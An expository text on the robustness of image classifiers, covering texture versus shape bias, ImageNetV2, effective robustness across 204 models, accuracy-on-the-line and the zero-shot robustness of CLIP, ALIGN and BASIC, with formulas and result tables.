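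The sketches have hardly any texture, so a network that was getting better at recognising shapes should recognise more of them. Most of the improvement on sketches came with the first change, colour distortion. The changes in the last two rows raised the share of shape decisions by 13.5 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches. The share is a ratio, so it also rises when a network only gets worse at recognising textures. In those two rows, the proportion of images that ResNet-50 assigned to the texture category fell from 30.7% to 23.3%.

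### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether images with conflicting cues can reveal what a network relies on. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two cues in an artificial picture and still depend on the other in ordinary photographs. They also raise three objections to the images and procedure of Geirhos and colleagues. The transferred "texture" often contains colours and recognisable bits of shape, such as parts of chairs. It covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives much more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

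They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 images from the same 16 categories and altered each in four ways. Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape but leaves parts such as a head or a wheel fairly complete. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges removes much of the texture, and conversion to greyscale removes the colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any image. They answered by clicking on written names instead of icons, or on a button for images they found unclear.

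The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

| Viewer | Shuffled, 9 pieces | Shuffled, 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
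| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still do well on shuffled images. The ResNet-50 with basic training instead lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, while it lost only a fifth when smoothing removed the texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Shuffling images into 36 pieces reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and spiders' webs, which have very distinctive patterns.

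The comparison between cues is less reliable than it appears from these figures, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling an image into 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could cause errors unrelated to missing shape. The scoring was also strict, because a network's answer counted as correct only if its probability was above one half. Accepting the most probable answer instead raises the score of 27.6 to 36.1, which is still very low.

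Comparing people and networks on the same alteration avoids the first of these problems. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20%, so that network did depend more on texture than people. It also depended more on intact local shapes. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images cut into 36 shuffled pieces and brought it almost level with the vision transformer. The original gap between the two networks therefore came largely from their training rather than from the difference between convolution and attention.

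In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images and found a further problem. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 means perfect agreement. If people could not tell what the texture was supposed to be, the fact that they chose the shape in 95.9% of decisions does not prove that they prefer shape when both cues are clear.

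Kim and colleagues made a set of 6,000 new images, each with a single cue from a class that is easy to recognise by it, such as the shape of an hourglass or the texture of a strawberry. They scored networks by how high the correct class ranked among all possible answers. By this measure ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, the result depends on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues picked ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and a different selection could change the result in either direction.

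The narrow finding from 2018 still holds. When style transfer gives an image conflicting shape and texture, ordinary ImageNet networks mostly classify it by texture, while people mostly classify it by shape. Training the networks on different images can make them favour shape instead. The claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture has not held up well, because breaking up local shapes greatly reduces their accuracy. There is also no good evidence that a stronger preference for shape makes a network robust in general.

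### Models trained with language

CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that training with captions makes a network rely more on what a picture is about and less on surface detail. But CLIP was also trained on far more images than the basic ResNet-50. DeiT and Swin, two transformers trained with class labels instead of captions, came close to CLIP, scoring 73.0 and 71.3 on images cut into 36 shuffled pieces.

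Many later systems connect an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model, so that a user can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such systems the original conflicting images and a list of the 16 categories. The systems followed the shape in 53% to 74% of their decisions, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. A widely used CLIP encoder scored about 60% by itself, and most of the systems stayed within a few points of their own encoder, so much of their preference for shape probably came from the encoder. Wording the question to ask for shape or for texture moved the share of shape decisions between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

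None of these comparisons separates the effect of language from that of more training images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) came closer by keeping the labelled images the same and adding only a language model with fixed weights. In one version, training encouraged the network to produce similar features for images whose classes had similar written descriptions. An airplane's description is closer in meaning to a ship's than to a frog's, and ordinary class labels don't convey this. On images whose shape and texture conflict, the guided networks relied noticeably more on shape. Accuracy on paintings and other artistic renditions rose from 10.6% to 15.0%. The experiments used TinyImageNet, a much smaller version of ImageNet, and accuracy on its ordinary images also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so some of the gain on renditions may just reflect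 a better network.

However, a model can develop a preference for shape without captions. On their new images, Kim and colleagues found this preference in both OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without any text.

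## The 204-model test and the measure of effective robustness

The comparisons so far have often depended on whether we count the percentage points a network loses or the share of its correct answers it keeps. Taori and colleagues avoided this choice by comparing each network with others that had the same accuracy on the standard test. They built on a pattern that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, which repeated the ImageNet test with new photographs.

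### ImageNetV2

Researchers had been developing networks on the same 50,000 validation images for years, so the best scores might partly reflect tuning to those images. To test this, Recht and colleagues collected new candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers judged these much as they had for ImageNet, along with some original validation images for comparison. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten new images whose selection frequencies had about the same distribution as the originals'. These 10,000 images make up the main version of ImageNetV2.

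Top-1 accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Network | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5L | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

The line new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 fits the results well. It gives 66.7% for ResNet-152, whose measured accuracy was 67.0%. The slope is evidence against tuning as the explanation for the drop in accuracy. The latest networks came after the most tuning, so they should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have contributed equally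 to every network's drop.

The choice of photographs affected accuracy. Two other versions of ImageNetV2 used the same candidates but favoured images that more workers had picked. On the version with an average selection frequency of 0.85, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original, and on the version with 0.93 it was 2.1 points higher.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that even the main version was harder than its makers intended. They compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time and look double-headed. Only ten or so workers judged each Flickr photograph, so some ambiguous ones scored well by luck. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for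 this bias, about 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Photographs with several objects are another possible cause of the drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels for about 48% of ImageNetV2's images, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such images. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 comparison with people counted any correct label, and ResNet-50 still lost 8.5 points while no person's score changed by more than one point. Photographs that quick workers pick less often may be harder for networks but not for careful people.

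### Effective and relative robustness

For comparing networks, the cause of the drop matters less than whether it affects them all alike. Recht and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which every photograph has a difficulty and every network has a skill *s*. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take a spread of 1 and let the average difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. A network with a skill of 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and one with a skill of 1.8 falls from 90% to 82%. The better network loses 8 points instead of 11, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. Its smaller loss comes entirely from its higher starting accuracy.

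Taori and colleagues corrected for this with effective robustness. If acc₁(*f*) is a model's accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on shifted ones, its effective robustness is

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

The baseline β(*x*) is the accuracy on shifted images expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy *x*. Standard models are those trained only on ImageNet, without any special method for robustness. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert these models' accuracies to logits, logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and fit a straight line to the results. Unlike a line through the raw percentages, this one never predicts a score below 0% or above 100%. Logits also give more weight to gains near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%.

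Suppose the fitted line is logit(*y*) = logit(*x*) − 0.58. This is only an illustration, but it comes within two points of every ImageNetV2 score in the table above. Subtracting 0.58 from a logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.56. A standard model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2.24 to 1, or 69.1%. At 90%, the odds of 9 to 1 become 5.04 to 1, or 83.4%. Now take two hypothetical models from Taori and colleagues:

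| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Expected, β | Effective robustness, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 69.1% | +5.9 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83.4% | −7.4 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images and much more accurate on ordinary ones, so a user might well prefer it. But given their accuracy on ordinary images, model A does far better on the shifted images than a standard model would, and model B does worse.

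Some researchers use "effective robustness" for a different measure. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. The two definitions rank models identically if their ordinary accuracy is the same, but can rank them differently otherwise. On the illustrative line, standard models with 80% and 90% ordinary accuracy both have a ρ of zero, while their ratios are 0.86 and 0.93.

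A high ρ is not enough to make a training method useful, because the method may lower accuracy on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model *f* into model *f*′:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted photographs shows how ρ and τ can differ. Taori and colleagues report a ρ of +1.40 points for it on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.77 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its standard ImageNet accuracy is only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. By the illustrative line, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 16 points lower than the ordinary network's, so τ is about −16.

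### The results on new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 published models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with some method for improving robustness and 30 trained on substantially more data, although these figures add up to only 194. Besides ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the natural shifts included frames from two video collections and three test sets that researchers still use widely:

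- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains 7,500 real photographs that its makers kept because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.
- ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, contains sketch-like images of all 1,000 classes.

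The standard models followed the fitted line closely. The usual measure of fit, *r*², is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, and it was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. These are some of the results that Taori and colleagues list for ImageNetV2:

| Model | Training images or method | ImageNet top-1 | ρ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | −0.28 |
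| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| PNASNet-5L | ImageNet | 82.7% | +0.21 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | ImageNet | 83.1% | +0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.6% | +0.55 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.4% | +1.26 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | JFT-300M, with self-training | 88.3% | +1.11 |
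| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | Full ImageNet | 84.8% | −1.35 |

AlexNet and EfficientNet-B5 differ by almost 27 points in accuracy on ordinary images, yet both are within 0.3 points of the line. New architectures made networks more accurate on the new photographs, by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicts. Methods designed to improve robustness, including AugMix, mostly had little effect on ρ here.

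More training data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. EfficientNet-L2 and ResNet-101 both used JFT-300M, but only EfficientNet-L2 was above the line. The wide BiT network, trained on the full ImageNet collection, was below the line, while a ResNet-152 trained on about half of that collection's classes had the highest ρ in the table. The amount of data therefore cannot be the only factor, but these models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison does not show which differences mattered.

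The gains were also small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with 8.6 for a standard model of the same accuracy. With 10,000 test images, chance could move a single score by up to about a point, though part of that error cancels out when models are compared on the same images. Taori and colleagues concluded in 2020 that robustness would probably require new algorithms as well as data. CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, later scored much further above the line, although some researchers object to judging web-trained models against a baseline of ImageNet-only models.

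### ImageNet-A and the shape of the baseline

Reviewers of Taori and colleagues' paper questioned whether a line through logits was the best baseline, and asked what to do with test sets it did not fit. It does not fit ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the level expected from guessing among its 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

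Taori and colleagues attribute most of this bend to how ImageNet-A's makers chose its images. Selecting photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong pushes its score, and those of weaker networks, almost to zero. A somewhat better network can then get many of these images right. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines for networks below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. A large improvement on ImageNet-A may mean only that a network is a few points better on ordinary photographs.

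### Augmentation and artistic renditions

The results on ImageNet-R are the main evidence that altered training images can help with a natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues developed DeepAugment, which sends each training photograph through an image-to-image network while randomly disturbing that network's weights and signals. The output usually still shows the object, but with strange colours and textures. They compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and renditions of the same 200 classes:

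| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Full ImageNet, about ten times the data | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet with both methods | 92.0% | 46.8% |

Using both methods added 10.7 points to accuracy on renditions and barely changed ordinary accuracy, while using ten times as much data added only 1.1 points on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues called this clear evidence that robustness methods can help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own test and confirmed the benefit, with a ρ of about 10 points for this ResNet-50. However, DeepAugment did not have this benefit on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

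The difference probably lies in what the shifts change. Renditions mostly change textures and colours, which DeepAugment also varies. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled on the French shopfronts, whichever augmentation method they tried.

Some models trained on more data had an even higher ρ on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points. But ImageNet's makers had told workers to leave out paintings and drawings, while a billion Instagram images surely include many. Taori and colleagues could not determine how many renditions were in these models' training data, so the result does not show how well the models would handle a style they were not trained on.

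### Synthetic and natural robustness

Among the nonstandard models, robustness to computer-made damage only weakly predicted robustness to new photographs, so testing with such damage is a poor way to avoid the expense of collecting them. Taori and colleagues compared these models' effective robustness on 38 kinds of corruption with that on ImageNetV2 and found a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For adversarial attacks, which change pixels very slightly in whatever way most misleads the network, the correlation was −0.05.

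Some correlations were stronger than the averages. The correlation between robustness to altered brightness and robustness on ImageNetV2 reached 0.56 in one version of the test. But Taori and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness, and its ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.28, hardly different from the −0.36 of the same network with ordinary training. Training on altered brightness evidently did not produce the robustness on ImageNetV2 that accompanied robustness to altered brightness in other models.

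In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) assembled 3,139 groups of neighbouring video frames, 57,897 frames in all. The frames within each group look nearly the same to people. A network passes a group only if it classifies every frame correctly. Under this rule, median accuracy fell by 16 points on one of their two collections and 10 on the other.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made predictions more consistent from frame to frame. Taori and colleagues measured an average ρ of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because both tasks require a network to ignore very small changes. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, and for ResNet-50 the average τ was −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second. The ordinary networks were less consistent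 but classified more of the groups correctly.

### How general the line is

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods much older than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the small-image test CIFAR-10, all these kinds of models followed a single line, with an *r*² of 0.997. They also found close fits for satellite photographs from later years and for computer-rendered objects under different lighting.

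They then varied the amount of training data. Models trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 were less accurate than those trained on all of it, but stayed on the same line. Longer training also moved models along the line without lifting them above it. More images of the same kind therefore improved accuracy on the shifted test only as much as expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy.

Training on images from a different source sometimes changed the relationship. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite photographs, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have prepared the networks for new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10's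 images without fine-tuning also departed from the usual line and lost less accuracy between the old and new tests.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. In their model, the images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also displaces their centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the two accuracies are related by

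Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 80% becomes 72% and one of 90% becomes 82%, whichever classifier produced it. The random displacement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions it is almost certainly close to a right angle with the direction the classifier uses. This argument fails if the training data contain information about the displacement. Images from another source may contain such information, which would allow a model trained on them to rise above the line.

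Real shifts do not always follow such a regular pattern. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The fit was also poor when Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an *r*² of 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check without labels whether accuracy on a new test follows a line. Across eight datasets, the rate at which pairs of models gave the same answer followed a line only where accuracy did.

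Higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower shifted accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases in Camelyon17 and in four of five other collections. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of datasets for *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They found that the two accuracies usually rose together, but that the relationship depended largely on the dataset. A baseline fitted on ImageNetV2 therefore may not hold for another test.

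## CLIP: learning from images and their captions

Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, extra training data raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only one or two points in the better cases. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, gained far more on several natural distribution shifts. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Radford, Kim and colleagues tested it on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled examples (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

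### Matching images with captions

CLIP trains two networks together. An image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers. A text encoder, which is also a transformer, turns a caption into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP scales each list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is their similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and −1 for opposite ones. For example, with two numbers per list, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0.

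In training, CLIP compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption, which gives a table of more than a billion similarities with the true pairs along the diagonal. It has to pick out the right caption for each image from the whole batch, and the right image for each caption. OpenAI argues in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, that to do this well, a network needs to recognise a wide variety of things and connect them with their names.

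The contrastive loss measures how far the model is from getting every match right. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, *N* is the number of pairs and τ is a number called the temperature, then

image loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) )

caption loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) )

contrastive loss = (image loss + caption loss) / 2

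The fraction inside each logarithm is a softmax, the same step that turned AlexNet's class scores into probabilities. In a batch of two pairs, a dog and a mug with their captions, each image might have a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other, with a temperature of 0.07. For the dog photograph, exp(0.30/0.07) is about 72.7 and exp(0.20/0.07) is about 17.4, so the correct caption gets a probability of 72.7 / (72.7 + 17.4), or about 81%. The other three comparisons give the same result, so the loss is −ln 0.81, or about 0.21. Equal probabilities would give a loss of 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of matching pairs and lower the rest.

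Dividing by a small temperature magnifies the differences between similarities. At a temperature of 1, the correct caption in this example would get a probability of only 52%. In a full batch at that temperature, even a similarity of 1 for the correct caption and −1 for every other caption would give the correct one a probability of just 0.02%, so training could never bring the loss close to zero. CLIP learns the temperature along with its other weights. So does ALIGN, a similar model from Google described in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021). ALIGN's temperature started at 1 and settled at about 1/64, which would raise the 81% in the example to 99.8%.

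The loss has two halves because the image loss alone would partly miss captions that are too generic to be useful. A caption such as "my picture" may be the best match for its own image yet fit thousands of others equally well, and the caption loss penalises this. The method also penalises some correct matches. A batch of 32,768 random pairs is likely to contain many dogs, and for each dog image, training treats the other dogs' captions as wrong even where they would fit.

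Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write the caption. In small and medium-sized experiments, training it to choose the right caption from a batch was 4 to 10 times more efficient, judged by accuracy on ImageNet. Using a vision transformer instead of a ResNet made training another three times more efficient. Training the best model still took two weeks on 256 graphics cards.

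### Turning class names into a classifier

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. To separate dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and CLIP chooses the prompt whose list is more similar to the image's list. For ImageNet, the user writes 1,000 prompts, one per class, and computes their lists once to reuse for every image.

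The result is a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, with weights that come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images.

A full phrase works better than a bare class name, probably because it looks more like the training text. ALIGN's developers, for example, had discarded texts of fewer than three words. They also used CLIP's several phrases for each class and averaged the resulting lists of numbers, which raised ALIGN's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.9 points.

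The best CLIP model, a large vision transformer, reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in this way, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. An earlier system by Ang Li and collaborators at Facebook, which learned from the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photographs, had reached 11.5%.

"Zero-shot" originally described programs that recognise classes they have not seen in training. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* that CLIP does not meet that definition. If someone uploads a picture named "my_golden_retriever.jpg", the file name can end up as the caption, which in effect gives the model a labelled example. The term now means only that the model gets no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on.

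Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 pictures of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without first seeing an example of any breed. The people averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for CLIP, but CLIP had probably learned from many pictures captioned with breed names. After seeing one picture of each breed, the people averaged 76%.

CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting objects or estimating the distance to the nearest car. It correctly classified only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people. The choice of class names can also change its results. When OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces with a list of labels that included "criminal" and "animal", CLIP assigned degrading labels like these to about 32% of the people aged 20 or under. Adding "child" to the list reduced this to about 9%.

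### The comparison with ResNet-101

A standard ResNet-101 happens to have exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model, which makes the two easy to compare. Radford and colleagues report these top-1 scores:

| Test | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
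| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |

The two models are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so higher accuracy there cannot explain these differences. Since ResNet-101 is a standard model, the last column also roughly measures CLIP's effective robustness. No earlier method had produced large gains on all of these tests. The largest BiT network had reached 58.7% on ObjectNet.

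The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is partly due to how the test's photographs were selected. They were chosen because ResNet-50 had misclassified them, and a ResNet-101 is likely to fail on many of the same ones. On ObjectNet, CLIP used the class names written by that test's makers. With ImageNet's names it scored 70.0%, so the names account for only 2.3 points of the 39.7-point difference.

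ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, and even a ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on ordinary photographs of those classes. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R therefore does not mean that it recognises paintings and toys better than photographs. For the same reason, the table is not a reliable measure of the robustness gap, the loss of accuracy between ordinary and shifted images. ResNet-101 averages 32.5% on the five shifted tests, 43.7 points below its ImageNet score, and CLIP averages 73.7%, only 2.5 points below its own. By this calculation, CLIP would have closed 94% of the gap.

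Radford and colleagues give a lower and fairer figure of "up to 75%", which is the best result among several CLIP models. They compared accuracy on each shifted test with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes, and they included two collections of video frames as well as the five tests above. They then compared the CLIP models' average loss of accuracy with that of standard models of equal ImageNet accuracy. Suppose a standard model falls from 85% on ordinary images to 45% on shifted ones. Closing 75% of this 40-point gap would leave a loss of 10 points, so a CLIP model with the same 85% on ordinary images would score 75% on the shifted ones.

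Smaller CLIP models were less accurate. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a version with a smaller vision transformer scored 63.4% on ImageNet and only 31.4% on ImageNet-A. The 77.1% in the table therefore depends on a large network as well as the training method.

The result also depends on which test is used as the reference. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, cite a study that used the Flickr collection YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet and found no model, including CLIP, significantly more robust than the rest. With ImageNet as the reference, Crabbé and colleagues found most zero-shot CLIP models far more robust than models trained on ImageNet labels, whether they measured effective robustness or the share of accuracy that a model keeps.

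### ALIGN and BASIC

Google soon repeated the result with two models that used different data and networks. OpenAI had built CLIP's dataset around a list of visual concepts common in English Wikipedia. Jia and colleagues did much less selection for ALIGN, one of the Google models. They took 1.8 billion images with alt text, the description a web page supplies for an image, and applied a few simple filters. One filter removed any text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080". Many poor captions remained, including "thumbnail for version as of 21".

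Having more pairs made up for their lower quality. In a smaller experiment, three million of these pairs gave much worse results than three million carefully cleaned ones, but twelve million gave better results than the cleaned set.

Pham and colleagues went further with BASIC, which used 6.6 billion image-caption pairs and a network of three billion weights. About five billion of the pairs came from a newer version of Google's JFT collection, whose images had class labels instead of captions. The team made a caption for each image by joining its labels with "and".

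| Test | ALIGN | BASIC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% | 85.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 75.8% | 85.6% |
| ObjectNet | 72.2% | 82.3% |

ALIGN used EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as its image encoder and scored within five points of CLIP on every test, so high robustness does not require a vision transformer. BASIC, whose image encoder combined convolution with attention, scored about ten points higher than CLIP on most of the tests.

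BASIC had excellent scores on sketches and unusual photographs, but it scored only 40.3% on the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits, compared with 88.3% for CLIP. Pham and colleagues attribute this to BASIC's training images, which included relatively few digits.

All three models differ from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues list the number of images, their source, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss as possible causes of CLIP's robustness, which only controlled experiments can separate. It is also unclear from the scores how many sketches and paintings like those in the tests were already in the models' web training data.

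### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

OpenAI compared models trained for a benchmark with a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so its score there should be a better guide to its performance elsewhere. To test this explanation, Radford and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed, replaced the weights derived from class names with a linear classifier trained on those images, and tested the model again.

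ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field roughly three years. Average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell on four other tests, by 1.9 points for ImageNet-A, 2.8 for ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 for ObjectNet and 4.7 for ImageNet-R. Accuracy on the two video collections hardly changed.

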